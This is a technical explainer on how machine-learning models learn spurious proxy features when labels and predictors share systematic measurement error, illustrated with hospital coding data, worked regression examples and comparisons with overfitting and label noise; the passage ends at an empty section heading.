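# Spurious features learned from measurement error shared by labels and predictors

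## What does it mean for labels and predictors to share a measurement error?

A machine-learning model that predicts illness or crime learns from records of illness or crime, and these records contain errors. Some of the errors follow a pattern. For example, one hospital records more diagnoses than another, or one police force makes more arrests. Often the source of the pattern also affects the model's input. The model can then learn to predict the error along with the actual illness or crime, and it will look accurate on any records that contain the same error.

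Hospitals, for example, turn each patient's stay into a list of diagnosis codes, largely for billing, and some do so more thoroughly than others. In *Association of Insurance Mix and Diagnostic Coding Practices*, Dragan, Desai and colleagues (2022) compared each patient's records across hospitals for 359,311 people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, using 1.6 million admissions to 153 hospitals in New York State. Patients who moved from the quarter of hospitals with the fewest privately insured patients to the quarter with the most gained 1.37 diagnoses, relative to patients who stayed within the bottom quarter. Patients who moved the other way lost 1.67. The pattern held for strokes, heart attacks and ambulance arrivals, where patients have little choice of hospital, which is evidence against the explanation that sicker patients chose better-funded hospitals.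 The chance of a diagnosis that earlier research had found easy to inflate, such as depression or neuropathy, rose with the hospital's share of privately insured patients, but the chance of one from a list that included epilepsy and multiple sclerosis did not.

Suppose a developer trains a model on these records to predict whether a patient's next admission will bring a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease, using the patient's past diagnoses. Patients of a thorough hospital have longer recorded histories. If they return to the same hospital, they are also more likely to have the disease recorded. Among equally ill patients, a long history therefore predicts the diagnosis, and the model partly learns how thoroughly the hospital records diagnoses.

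Omissions work in the same way as additions. *Incidence and Variation of Discrepancies in Recording Chronic Conditions* (Assareh, Achat and colleagues, 2016) examined hospital admissions in New South Wales, Australia, for patients whose earlier records listed a chronic condition. Hypertension was missing from 51% of the later admissions and diabetes from 19%. Differences between public hospitals accounted for 1% to 9.4% of the variation, depending on the condition, so a hospital's habits are one source of error among several. These habits also change. After adjustment for the mix of patients and hospitals, the rate of missing diabetes codes fell from 47.7% in 2010 to 7.3% in 2014, so little would have remained of the pattern a model had learned from the 2010 data.

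### Constructs, true values and labels

In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on many past cases. Each case has predictors, which are input variables such as age, past diagnoses or the pixels of a scan, and a label, which is the recorded answer for that case. Training adjusts the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The developer then tests the model on held-out data, which are cases not used in training. The training procedure has access only to the recorded labels, not to the true answers. When a label is wrong and the error can be predicted from the predictors, training rewards the model for reproducing it.

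The *construct* is what the developer wants to know, such as illness, offending or the toxicity of an online comment. Usually nobody can observe it directly. The *true value* is the construct's value for one case, free of measurement error. The *recorded label* is the value in the data set, which is a measurement of the true value. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies this view to human annotators' labels, treating each as a noisy version of an underlying true label.

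A *proxy label* records something related to the construct instead of the construct itself. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples: re-arrest for reoffending, the cost of care for medical need, loan default for creditworthiness, and a supervisor's review for job performance. The paper divides model building into a measurement step, in which developers choose what will stand for the construct, and a prediction step, in which the model learns to predict that stand-in from the inputs. Every predictive model has a measurement step, though developers often leave it unstated, and held-out data test only the prediction step. To draw attention to the measurement step, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues that asks what worries would remain if a model predicted the proxy label perfectly. In the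 hospital example, such a model would reproduce every coding error.

### Random and systematic error

In the classical model of measurement error, each measurement is the true value plus noise that averages to zero, so the mean of many repeated measurements approaches the truth. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* cites evidence that food diaries violate this model, because a person's errors depend on what the person really ate and are similar from one diary to the next. A more realistic model is W = ψ + θX + ε, where X is true intake, W is the intake recorded in the diary, ψ is a constant shift, θ scales the true intake, and the remaining errors ε can correlate across one person's diaries. The classical model is the special case where ψ = 0, θ = 1 and the errors are uncorrelated. Repeating the diary does not make it possible to estimate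 the shift, the scaling or the correlation, because each new diary can repeat the old error.

*Systematic error* is error that follows a pattern and does not average out. A model's developer therefore can't remove it by collecting more data from the same source. If hospitals under-record hypertension, for example, a dataset of a million of their records will still understate how common it is.

### Four ways for labels and predictors to go wrong

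Label error is random when, for example, a clerk mistypes one diagnosis in ten, whoever the patient is. No input then carries information about which labels are wrong, but the errors can still distort the model's predictions. If they turn a tenth of positive labels negative and a tenth of negative labels positive, a patient with a 2% chance of the disease has an 11.6% chance of a positive label (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), and the model will learn the higher figure. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that even random errors in categorical labels bias a model's predictions. In this example, however, the errors don't change how patients rank by risk. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, note that a model may still learn the correct boundary between ill and healthy under purely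 random noise. It then performs better than a test on equally noisy labels would suggest.

An accurate input can still predict errors in the label. This happens, for example, when doctors miss a disease more often in women and the patient's sex is one of the inputs. Petersen and colleagues mention coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disease of the heart's small vessels that researchers believe is underdiagnosed mainly in women. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) calls this "covariate-related misclassification", meaning that the probability of recording the wrong outcome depends on one or more predictors.

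*Outcome-dependent predictor error.* *Writing a discussion section* gives an example in which a researcher uses reported depression to predict lung cancer, but lung cancer patients over-report symptoms of depression, perhaps to express a need for care. The example shows that measurement error can make an association look stronger as well as weaker. The cancer label may be entirely correct. A model trained on such data would learn a real signal of who has cancer, but that signal comes from patients' response to being ill, so the model would probably do badly on people who do not yet know they are ill.

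In the central case of shared measurement error, a single source of systematic error affects both the recorded label and at least one predictor, so their errors are correlated. For example, one hospital's coders may write both the patient's history and the diagnosis that the model must predict. The source can be a person; *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* considers a study in which parents reported both the exposure and the outcome. The source can also be a system of record-keeping. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 3*, imagines a historian who asks whether belief in powerful gods made ancient societies more complex. Societies with better records would leave fuller evidence of both, so the records alone could create an apparent link. Software can be the source too. In *Classification errors distort findings in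 automated speech processing*, an automatic classifier estimates how much different kinds of speaker talk, and its mistakes can produce wholly spurious correlations between those amounts.

Epidemiologists have an exact definition of independent and dependent errors for two categorical variables. Let A and Y be a patient's true exposure and outcome, B and Z the recorded versions, and L the patient's other characteristics. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) defines the errors as independent if, given Y, A and L, B carries no further information about Z, and as dependent otherwise. Errors in hospital coding are dependent because, even if we knew everything about a patient's past and present health, we could still learn something about the coder from the old codes, and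 so about the next code.

The same work shows how much this can distort an estimate. In its data on 33,007 people, those who took statins after a heart attack had lower odds of a second one within a year, with an odds ratio of 0.573 after adjustment for confounding (1 would mean no difference). Penning de Vries and colleagues then deliberately added errors to both variables. An analysis that ignored the errors gave 1.120, turning an apparent benefit into a slight apparent harm. Correcting the outcome alone gave 0.934, still far from the original figure. The added errors were of several kinds, including dependent errors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared part.

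Much theory about prediction from messy data starts by assuming that measurement errors are not shared. Lee-St. John, Lawson and Piechowski-Jozwiak (2026) argue in *From Garbage to Gold* that a great many error-prone predictors can outperform a few clean ones. Their theory grew out of a hospital model for stroke and heart attack. Its baseline, which they later relax, assumes that, given the true values, an error in one predictor is unrelated to errors in the others. This assumption fails if a hospital's coding department affects the errors in hundreds of predictors. If the department also affects the errors in the label, the agreement among those predictors partly reflects an error they share with the label.

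### The spurious proxy feature

A *spurious proxy feature* helps predict the recorded label because it tracks the label's error, not the true value. Comparing cases with the same true value would reveal it. For example, if the feature still separates equally ill patients who received the diagnosis from those who did not, it is tracking error. Developers can seldom make this comparison directly because they rarely have the true values.

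A flexible model can build the spurious feature out of many predictors when no single column records it. For instance, it can use the overall length of a patient's history even if the developer has left out the hospital's name. The feature usually also carries some real information. A long list of past diagnoses points to thorough coding and to poor health, and the model will use it for both.

Shared measurement error and predictable label error both produce spurious proxy features, because in each case an input is correlated with the label's error. They need different remedies, however. A more accurate patient history would weaken the feature that comes from hospital coding. But if a model learns that doctors miss a disease in women, a better record of patients' sex would not help, because that record is already accurate. The developer has to improve the label or change how they use the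 predictor.

### The names that different fields use

Several disciplines ran into the problem separately, and their names for it cover different ground.

| Name | Where it is current | What it covers | Does it require error in a predictor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target variable bias | Research on human–AI decision-making | Several sources of difference between the outcome of interest and its proxy label | No |
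| Label bias, broad sense | Medical machine learning | Any label error that is not completely random within a patient group | No |
| Label bias, narrow sense | Algorithmic fairness | A proxy label whose relation to the construct differs between subgroups | No |
| Dependent misclassification | Epidemiology | Errors in exposure and outcome that remain associated given the true values | Yes |
| Common method variance | Psychometrics | Variation that measures share because they came by the same method or from the same source | Yes, when one measure serves to predict another |

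Target variable bias is the broadest term. Guerdan and colleagues use it for five problems, of which only outcome measurement error concerns labels that measure the construct badly. The other four (intervention effects, selective labels, selection bias and confounding) arise when decisions change the outcome or determine whose outcome is recorded. For example, courts can observe re-arrest only among defendants they released. Their definition of outcome measurement error does not depend on whether the predictors contain the same error, so a paper on target variable bias may not discuss shared error.

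The term "label bias" has two meanings. Petersen and colleagues use it broadly, so over-diagnosis at one hospital would count. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) use it more narrowly in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. Their main example is a model that predicted healthcare spending as a proxy for the need for care. It estimated spending well for all groups, but at the same risk score Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients. In this narrower sense, a difference in coding between two hospitals counts as label bias only if it affects the compared subgroups unequally. If both groups used both hospitals equally, a fairness audit could find no label bias even though the model was learning the hospitals' coding habits.

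"Systematic" error has more than one meaning. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), which studies software that sorts texts into categories, calls error in an outcome systematic when it correlates with a predictor. This definition is narrower than "error that does not average out" because it excludes a constant overcount. The paper also reviewed earlier studies that used such software. Of these, 85% reported measures of its accuracy, but only 19% explicitly reported that it had misclassified texts.

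The terms closest in meaning to shared measurement error are dependent misclassification and common method variance, and some researchers use both for the same concern. But common method variance refers to a cause, the method or source that the measures share, whereas dependent misclassification refers to a statistical pattern, whatever its cause. *Work-life conflict and associations with work- and nonwork-related factors*, a Swiss survey study, lists both as risks because it measured work-life conflict and health using the same respondents' answers. It describes the risk as low because work-life conflict was associated with every health problem to a similar degree, and the same error seemed unlikely to affect all of them. This defence is weak, because respondents who tend to report trouble of every kind would produce the same pattern.

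## How does a model come to rely on a feature that carries only error?

Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic, and two unrelated conditions, A and B, each affect 20% of them. Then 40 people have both conditions, 160 have only A, 160 have only B, and 640 have neither. Because of a fault, the clinic's software records both conditions for 10% of people, whatever their health, and records the other 900 people correctly.

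Of the 900 correct records, 36 show both conditions, 144 only A, 144 only B and 576 neither. The 100 faulty records all show both, which raises the first count to 136. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no association, is the first count times the last, divided by the product of the middle two. The true counts give 40 × 640 / (160 × 160) = 1, and the recorded counts give 136 × 576 / (144 × 144), or about 3.8.

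| | Truth | Records with one shared error | Records with two separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | 40 | 136 | 78 |
| Only A | 160 | 144 | 202 |
| Only B | 160 | 144 | 202 |
| Neither | 640 | 576 | 518 |
| Odds ratio | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

In the last column, the software records A for a random 10% of people and B for a separate random 10%. Each condition then appears in 280 records, as it does with the shared error, but A and B remain unrelated.

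Suppose a developer trains a model to predict recorded B from recorded A. With the shared error, B appears in 136 of the 280 records that show A (49%) and in 144 of the 720 that do not (20%). The model learns these two rates because they fit the labels best. But only 56 of the 280 people with A on their record really have B (36 from the correct records and 20 from the faulty ones), which is 20%, the same as for everyone else. A record of A therefore doesn't help predict who really has B, and the model predicts a higher rate for people with that record only because of the software fault.

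*Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) classifies measurement errors by whether they are dependent and whether they are differential. Errors are differential when the chance of an error in one variable depends on the true value of the other. The software fault produces errors that are dependent but not differential, because people with A are no more likely than others to get a false record of B. Dependence alone is therefore enough to create the association.

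Real errors are usually harder to separate. Tang, Lyles and colleagues (2013), in *Extended Matrix and Inverse Matrix Methods Utilizing Internal Validation Data*, studied two vaginal infections in 916 women, each of whom had both a cheap test and a more accurate one for each infection. The odds ratio between the infections was 4.65 with the cheap tests and 3.13 with the accurate ones. Errors that were neither dependent nor differential would normally have weakened the association. Tang and colleagues then corrected the cheap results, using the accurate ones for only a quarter of the women. A correction that allowed for both dependent and differential errors fitted best and gave 3.24, while one that allowed only for differential errors gave 3.48 and one that allowed for neither gave 4.84. Most of the improvement came from allowing for differential errors, so dependence may explain only a small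 part of the inflation. The estimates are too imprecise to settle this, as the interval around 3.24 runs from 1.14 to 5.35.

### A worked example with two predictors

The same thing happens when the variables are continuous, and a linear model makes it possible to calculate exactly how much harm the error does. Let T be how ill a patient is and M how thoroughly the patient's hospital records diagnoses. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent. The recorded label is a severity score that the hospital computes from the diagnosis codes of the next stay:

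Y = T + 0.5M + e

Here e is random error with variance 0.25. The model has two predictors:

X1 = T + u1 and X2 = M + u2

X1 could be a blood test that measures the illness imperfectly, and X2 could be the number of minor complaints in the patient's history. Then u2 reflects the complaints the patient really had, which we assume are unrelated to T, and M reflects how thoroughly the hospital wrote them down. Both u1 and u2 have variance 1 and are independent of everything else.

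X2 has no effect on Y and no connection with T, but X2 and Y are correlated because M affects both. Causal diagrams show each effect as an arrow, and *Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* uses their term "biasing path" for a route like the one between X2 and Y through M.

A linear model predicts w1·X1 + w2·X2, and training chooses the weights that make the mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and label) as small as possible. Because X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, the best weight for each is its covariance with the label divided by its own variance:

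- Var(X1) = Var(T) + Var(u1) = 2, and Cov(X1, Y) = Var(T) = 1, so w1 = 1/2 = 0.5.
- Var(X2) = Var(M) + Var(u2) = 2, and Cov(X2, Y) = 0.5 × Var(M) = 0.5, so w2 = 0.5/2 = 0.25.

The best predictor of the label is therefore 0.5·X1 + 0.25·X2. If all the variables follow normal distributions, no other function of X1 and X2 predicts the label better, so a more sophisticated algorithm would learn the same formula. With more records from the same hospitals, the model would only estimate the 0.25 more precisely.

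| Model | Mean squared error on the label Y | Mean squared error on the true value T |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5·X1 + 0.25·X2 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The label has variance 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Each predictor reduces the error on the label by its squared covariance with Y divided by its variance, which is 1²/2 = 0.5 for X1 and 0.5²/2 = 0.125 for X2. Predicting the true value T with 0.5·X1 alone leaves an error of 0.5. Adding 0.25·X2, which is unrelated to T, raises that error by its variance, 0.25² × 2 = 0.125. The reduction in error on the label equals the increase in error on the true value whenever the added predictor is unrelated to both T and the other predictors.

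Adding X2 raises the correlation between the predictions and the label from 0.58 to 0.65, but lowers their correlation with the true value from 0.71 to 0.63. The model therefore becomes worse at ranking patients by how ill they are, which a developer could not fix by multiplying all predictions by a constant.

The errors also differ between hospitals. Suppose two hospitals have equally ill patients on average, but one has M = 1 and the other has M = −1. The model with X1 alone gives both groups the same average prediction. With X2 included, the average is 0.25 at the thorough hospital and −0.25 at the other. If the predictions decided who received extra care, patients at the second hospital would be less likely to receive it because of how their hospital keeps records.

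### When the weight disappears

Other values of the coefficients show what the model's reliance on X2 depends on. Let the label be Y = T + bM + e and the second predictor X2 = cM + u2, so that b and c say how strongly the source of error affects each. The weight on X2 is then

w2 = b·c·Var(M) / (c²·Var(M) + Var(u2))

With b = 0.5, c = 1 and variances of 1, this gives the 0.25 above. If b = 0, the label does not contain M and the weight is zero, however badly M distorts the predictor. If c = 0, the hospital does not influence the patient's history and the weight is also zero. For a given b and c = 1, the weight is largest when X2 measures M exactly, as the hospital's name might. Then Var(u2) = 0 and w2 = b, so the model reproduces all of the hospital's coding error. Its error falls to 0.75 on the label and rises to 0.75 on the true value.

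This formula assumes that X1 is free of M. Often it will not be, because the hospital also produced the record that the developer uses to measure the illness. Let X1 = T + aM + u1, keep c = 1 and keep T, M, u1 and u2 at variance 1. The weight on X2 becomes

w2 = (2b − a) / (4 + a²)

Suppose a = 0.5. If the label is free of M, the weight on X2 is about −0.12, and X2 is useful because the model uses it to subtract some of the hospital's influence from X1. If the label contains M with b = 0.5, the weight is about +0.12, and the model adds to the hospital's influence when it should be removing it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a general theorem about such reversals and applies it to arrest records. A weight of zero does not prove that the label is free of M. With b = 0.5 and a = 1, the weight on X2 is zero because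 X1 already brings in the amount of M that best predicts the label.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, give a formula that covers any number of predictors. Let β be the weights that a linear regression would find if it could use the true values. Next, take the label's error, meaning the recorded label minus the true value, and regress it on all the predictors and the true value together. Call the resulting weights α for the predictors and γ for the true value. Regression on the recorded label then finds the weights

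(1 + γ)β + α

(The paper defines the error with the opposite sign, but the formula holds for the definition given here.)

An error that grows or shrinks with the true value, as in the food diaries, makes γ nonzero. This multiplies every weight by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of cases unchanged as long as the factor is positive. The α part gives extra weight to each predictor that helps to predict the error, and this can change the ranking. In the example above, β is (0.5, 0), γ is 0 and α is (0, 0.25), so the weights are (0.5, 0.25). The formula also covers accurate predictors of label error, such as a patient's sex, because it does not require the predictors to contain errors of their own.

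### How this differs from the usual spurious correlation

Machine-learning researchers often use "spurious correlation" even when the labels are correct. Photographs of boats tend to have blue backgrounds, so a model may learn to recognise boats partly by the background. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) analyse this case mathematically in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. In their set-up, the label depends only on a core feature, such as the object in the picture, which is correlated with a spurious feature, such as the background. To measure how far a model relies on the background, they replace the object with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label.

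For ordinary linear regression, this covariance is zero on average, because the background adds no information about the label once the model has the object as an input. The covariance can become positive when the developer uses ridge regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, because that sum is smaller when correlated inputs share the weight. Developers have a reason to accept this, since Bombari and Mondelli show that the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where the model relies on the spurious feature.

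In the hospital example, the same covariance is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 with no penalty, because X2 adds information about the label through M. Changing the penalty does not help. Since X1 and X2 are uncorrelated and have the same variance, a ridge penalty shrinks both weights in the same proportion, and X2 keeps half the weight of X1 at every strength. Removing regularisation to stop a model relying on blue backgrounds would therefore leave a reliance on hospital coding in place.

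### How a model builds the feature from many columns

Even if a developer who knows about M finds and deletes a column like X2, the model can reconstruct it from columns that each barely reflect M. Suppose the data contain 100 columns in its place, one for each of 100 minor complaints, and each column equals 0.1M plus independent noise with variance 1. Each column's correlation with the label is then only about 0.04, and the correlation between any two columns is about 0.01, so neither correlation would attract attention.

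If we add the 100 columns together and divide by ten, however, we get M plus noise with variance 1, which is the old X2. The best linear model does this by giving each column a weight of 0.025. Its errors are the same as before, 0.875 on the label and 0.625 on the true value. With 400 such columns, the error on the label would fall to 0.80 and the error on the true value would rise to 0.70. Lee-St. John and colleagues rely on averaging to measure a patient's health, but the same averaging also turns many faint traces of a hospital's habits into a good measure of those habits.

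Decision trees and neural networks can also use combinations of features that a weighted sum would miss. For instance, the number of diagnoses in a patient's history depends on the number of hospital visits and on how much the hospital wrote down each time. Neither count alone is a good measure of thoroughness, but the number of diagnoses per visit is a better one. Even if the developer does not supply this ratio, a decision tree can approximate it by splitting patients first by visits and then by diagnoses, and a neural network can compute something similar in its inner layers. Training favours any combination that brings the predictions closer to the labels, whether it tracks T or M.

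Bombari and Mondelli study how readily flexible models pick up such patterns, using a random features model, a simple network in which the first layer is random and fixed and only the last is trained. They show that it behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty whose effective strength depends on the number of parameters. They also link a model's reliance on a spurious feature to the feature's "simplicity", which they relate to how much the spurious inputs vary along their most variable direction. Thorough coding raises many columns at once, which produces a direction of high variance. This suggests that a flexible model would learn it easily, but that is an extrapolation, since the labels in their analysis contain no error from the spurious feature.

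### Why importance scores do not expose it

Developers often use feature-importance scores to check what a model relies on. One method removes a feature, retrains the model and measures how much the error rises. Another, permutation importance, keeps the trained model but shuffles the feature's values among the cases, which breaks any connection between the feature and the label. The table gives both scores for the example with X1 and X2. A developer can compute the first two columns of figures, but would need the true values to compute the last two.

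| Rise in mean squared error | X1, scored on the label | X2, scored on the label | X1, scored on the true value | X2, scored on the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the column and retrain | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Shuffle the column | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |

When the model is scored on the label, both methods correctly show that X2 helps to predict it, with a quarter of the importance of X1. When the model is scored on the true value, removal shows that it would be more accurate without X2. Shuffling does not show this, because a shuffled X2 adds as much irrelevant variation to the predictions as the original did, which leaves the error at 0.625.

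Shapley values, a third kind of score, divide a single prediction among the inputs without using the label. For a patient with X2 = 2, X2 contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to the prediction. This value accurately describes the model's calculation, but it does not show whether X2 tracks illness or record-keeping.

A developer might be suspicious of a strange feature with a high score. But Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that people who favour giving a model all available data can reply that a feature can be important for prediction without any causal link to the outcome. This is true, and it makes the high score seem harmless. A spurious proxy feature can also look plausible. For example, a doctor would probably believe that a long list of minor complaints predicts severe illness.

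When the model builds the feature from many columns, the scores for single columns become too small to notice. In the version with 100 columns, shuffling any one of them raises the error on the label by about 0.0013, compared with 1.0 for X1. Shuffling all 100 together, so that each patient receives another patient's whole set of complaints, raises the error by 0.25, as shuffling X2 did. But to run that test, a developer must already suspect that the columns belong together. Even then, the developer could not tell from the score whether the columns reflect illness or coding without a second label whose errors do not come from the hospital.

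## How does this differ from overfitting?

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training sample. Suppose we add a third predictor to the linear example, a random number X3 that hospital software assigns to each patient, scaled to have a variance of 2 like X1 and X2. X3 has nothing to do with illness or coding, but in any finite sample it will correlate slightly with the label by chance, so training will give it a small weight. X2, the number of minor complaints on record, is also unrelated to illness, but its weight comes from a correlation that holds across all patients these hospitals record, including future ones.

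The two weights therefore behave differently under the checks that developers use against overfitting.

| Check | Weight on X3 (overfitting) | Weight on X2 (shared error) |
|---|---|---|
| Train on 10,000 cases instead of 100 | Typical size falls from 0.07 to 0.007 | Stays near 0.25 |
| Test on held-out data | Raises the error on the labels | Lowers the error on the labels |
| Penalise large weights | A mild penalty removes it, given enough data | A penalty that removes it also halves the weight on X1 |
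| Repeat on a fresh sample measured in the same way | Changes size and often sign | Comes out near 0.25 again |

### More data

The standard error of the weight on X3 is √(unexplained variance / (number of cases × variance of X3)). This is √(0.875 / (100 × 2)), or about 0.07, with 100 cases and about 0.007 with 10,000. The weight on X2 has the same standard error, but its estimates centre on 0.25. Most of them lie between 0.12 and 0.38 with 100 cases, and between 0.24 and 0.26 with 10,000.

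On average, the accidental weight on X3 adds about 0.009 to the mean squared error with 100 cases and 0.00009 with 10,000. X2 adds 0.125 to the error on the true value regardless of the number of cases.

More data can even increase the harm. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next cases for people to label. They used 1994 US census data, with a positive label for people who earned more than $50,000 a year, about a third of men and a tenth of women. They treated this label as a flawed measure of something like deserving a high income, and simulated the true values by switching randomly chosen women from negative to positive until both sexes had the same rate. Training started with five women and five men and added one label at a time, up to 200. They repeated this on ten random splits of the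 data, with 70% for training and 30% for testing.

The researchers tested five algorithms, three of which aim to reduce unfairness while collecting labels. When they scored the model from one of these three, fair active learning, on the recorded labels, it was more accurate for women than for men, and the gap shrank as labels accumulated. When they scored the same model on the simulated true values, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. The other four algorithms gave similar results.

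The second experiment used 1,471 tweets that 170 crowd workers had marked as offensive or not, about ten workers per tweet. For training, Li and colleagues kept only one label per tweet, from the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. Their reference labels came from majority votes of workers who had been told to consider the context. Again, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of tweet shrank on the recorded labels and grew on the reference labels. In both experiments, the algorithm that looked fairest on the recorded labels was the least fair on the better labels.

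A likely explanation is that a model trained on ten cases has learned very little, including the labels' bias, and that it picks up the bias as it learns more. However, the experiments study label error that depends on a person's sex or a tweet's dialect, and they do not show that the same error affected the predictors. The tweet labels were also a deliberate worst case.

### Held-out data, penalties and fresh samples

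Overfitting shows up on held-out data because a chance pattern in one sample does not recur in another. The next table gives the average errors for linear models trained on 100 cases, assuming that all variables are normally distributed.

| Predictors | Error on training labels | Error on held-out labels | Error on held-out true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| X1 and X2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
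| X1, X2 and 50 random columns like X3 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 1.59 |

The model with 50 random columns fits its training labels best and does worst on held-out data, so a developer would reject it. But adding X2 to X1 lowers error on held-out labels while making the model worse at predicting the true value. Training and held-out error are also almost equal, so the gap between them wouldn't arouse suspicion.

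Regularisation works against overfitting because accidental weights are usually small, and a penalty can shrink them with little loss of accuracy. With shared measurement error, however, a ridge penalty leaves X2 with half the weight of X1 at every strength, as the previous section showed. In a large sample, no ridge penalty brings the error on the true value below 0.60, whereas leaving out X2 brings it to 0.50.

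The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights and can set some of them to exactly zero. When predictors are uncorrelated, it subtracts a fixed amount from the size of each predictor's covariance with the label before dividing by the variance. With 10,000 cases, subtracting 0.03 would remove nearly all columns like X3 but lower the weight on X2 only from 0.25 to 0.235. Removing X2 would require subtracting 0.5, which would also cut the weight on X1 from 0.5 to 0.25. The error on the label would then rise from 0.875 to 1.125, so a developer who chose the penalty by held-out error would not choose one that large.

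Repeating the study on new patients from the same hospitals would not expose the problem either. X3 would get a new chance weight, as likely to be negative as positive, and the developer would see that the first result had been chance. But the weight on X2 would replicate, and it could do so at other hospitals too if thorough coding there also lengthens patients' histories and raises their severity scores. A new sample exposes the problem only if someone measures the label differently. For instance, if nurses who never see the hospital's codes scored each patient's illness, the weight on X2 would fall to about zero.

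### Benign overfitting

Neural networks can fit every label in a noisy training set and still predict new cases well, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) works out when this happens in a linear model with more predictors than cases. In such a model, many sets of weights fit the training labels perfectly, and the paper studies the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

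Their explanation is that the model can hide random label errors in a large number of unimportant directions, meaning combinations of predictors that vary little from case to case. Let n be the number of training cases and k the number of important directions. Let R be the effective number of unimportant ones, which is their actual number if they all have the same variance. The harm from random label errors is then roughly proportional to

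k/n + n/R

Overfitting does little harm when the sample is much larger than the number of important directions, k, and much smaller than the number of unimportant ones. The exact theorem defines k by how the variance is spread over the directions, and a separate condition ensures that the model doesn't shrink the useful weights too much.

We can see this by adding 10,000 random columns to the predictors X1 and X2, each with a variance of only 0.001, and training on 100 cases. The model fits all 100 labels exactly. It spreads the random part of the labels over 10,000 tiny weights, which have almost no effect on a new patient's prediction. The error on held-out labels is about 0.90, close to the 0.875 of the best possible linear model. But X2 still receives a weight of about 0.24, and the error on the true value is about 0.64, almost the same as for the model with only X1 and X2. The extra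 columns fit the random error e, but the hospital's coding habits still affect the predictions.

The theory's guarantees do not cover such habits. Bartlett and colleagues compare the model with the weights that best predict the recorded label, which in our example are 0.5 and 0.25. They count only the remaining error as noise, and they assume that it averages zero for any values of the predictors. Any label error that the predictors can predict is therefore part of the target. Overfitting is "benign" in this theory if the model comes close to the target, including the weight of 0.25 on X2.

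Even random errors can do harm. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that adding random labels to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, made benign overfitting fail, though widening the network reduced the damage. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (Shamir, 2022) shows that benign overfitting generally does not occur in linear regression when the true relationship may not be linear. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) finds that results for normally distributed data can differ greatly from those for other distributions.

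*Benign Overfitting of Non-Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression with Correlated Noise* (Tsuda and Imaizumi, 2023) appears to extend benign overfitting to errors correlated with the predictors. It assumes that part of the variation in the predictors comes from instrumental variables, which are unrelated to the label's error, while the rest may be correlated with that error. Under certain conditions, the weights of a model that fits every label perfectly approach the true weights as the sample grows.

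However, Tsuda and Imaizumi measure closeness only through the part of the predictors that the instrumental variables explain. In their simplest case, that part and the remainder lie in separate directions, so a wrong weight in the direction of the correlated error does not count. In the hospital example, this would be like judging the model while ignoring how it responds to the coding department. A real prediction uses the whole patient record, so the result does not show that the model's predictions would be free of the shared error.

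### Uniform and concentrated label errors

In classification, where the label is a category, the damage from label errors depends on where they fall. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (NeurIPS 2022), Oyen, Kucer and colleagues analysed this for an ideal classifier that always chooses the most probable label.

Suppose there are ten classes and 80% of labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. In each class, 20% of cases have the correct label and about 9% have each wrong label. The correct label is still the most common, so the classifier can find it, and this remains true until the error rate reaches 90%. If all the errors in a class go to the same wrong label, that label becomes more common than the correct one once the error rate passes 50%.

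Errors concentrated among similar cases can harm a classifier at much lower rates. For example, if 10% of all labels are wrong and every error falls in a region that holds 15% of the cases, two thirds of the labels in that region are wrong, and the classifier will learn the wrong answer there.

Oyen and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. Label errors did the most harm when most of them fell on the clearest cases, far from any boundary between classes. Errors in this pattern lowered accuracy markedly when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong, whereas networks tolerated evenly spread errors until the error rate came close to the predicted limits.

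The differences were much smaller on photographs. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a standard network classified 78% to 81% of images correctly when the errors depended only on the class, and 77% to 79% when they also depended on the image. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were about 57% and 54%. The artificial data show how harmful concentrated errors can be, but may exaggerate their usual effect.

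The same experiments show that random and predictable errors have opposite effects on test scores. With evenly spread errors, the networks scored badly on held-out labels that contained the same kind of error but well on clean ones. The noisy test therefore understated their performance, whereas a spurious proxy feature makes a model look better than it is.

### Orthogonal and collinear outcome error

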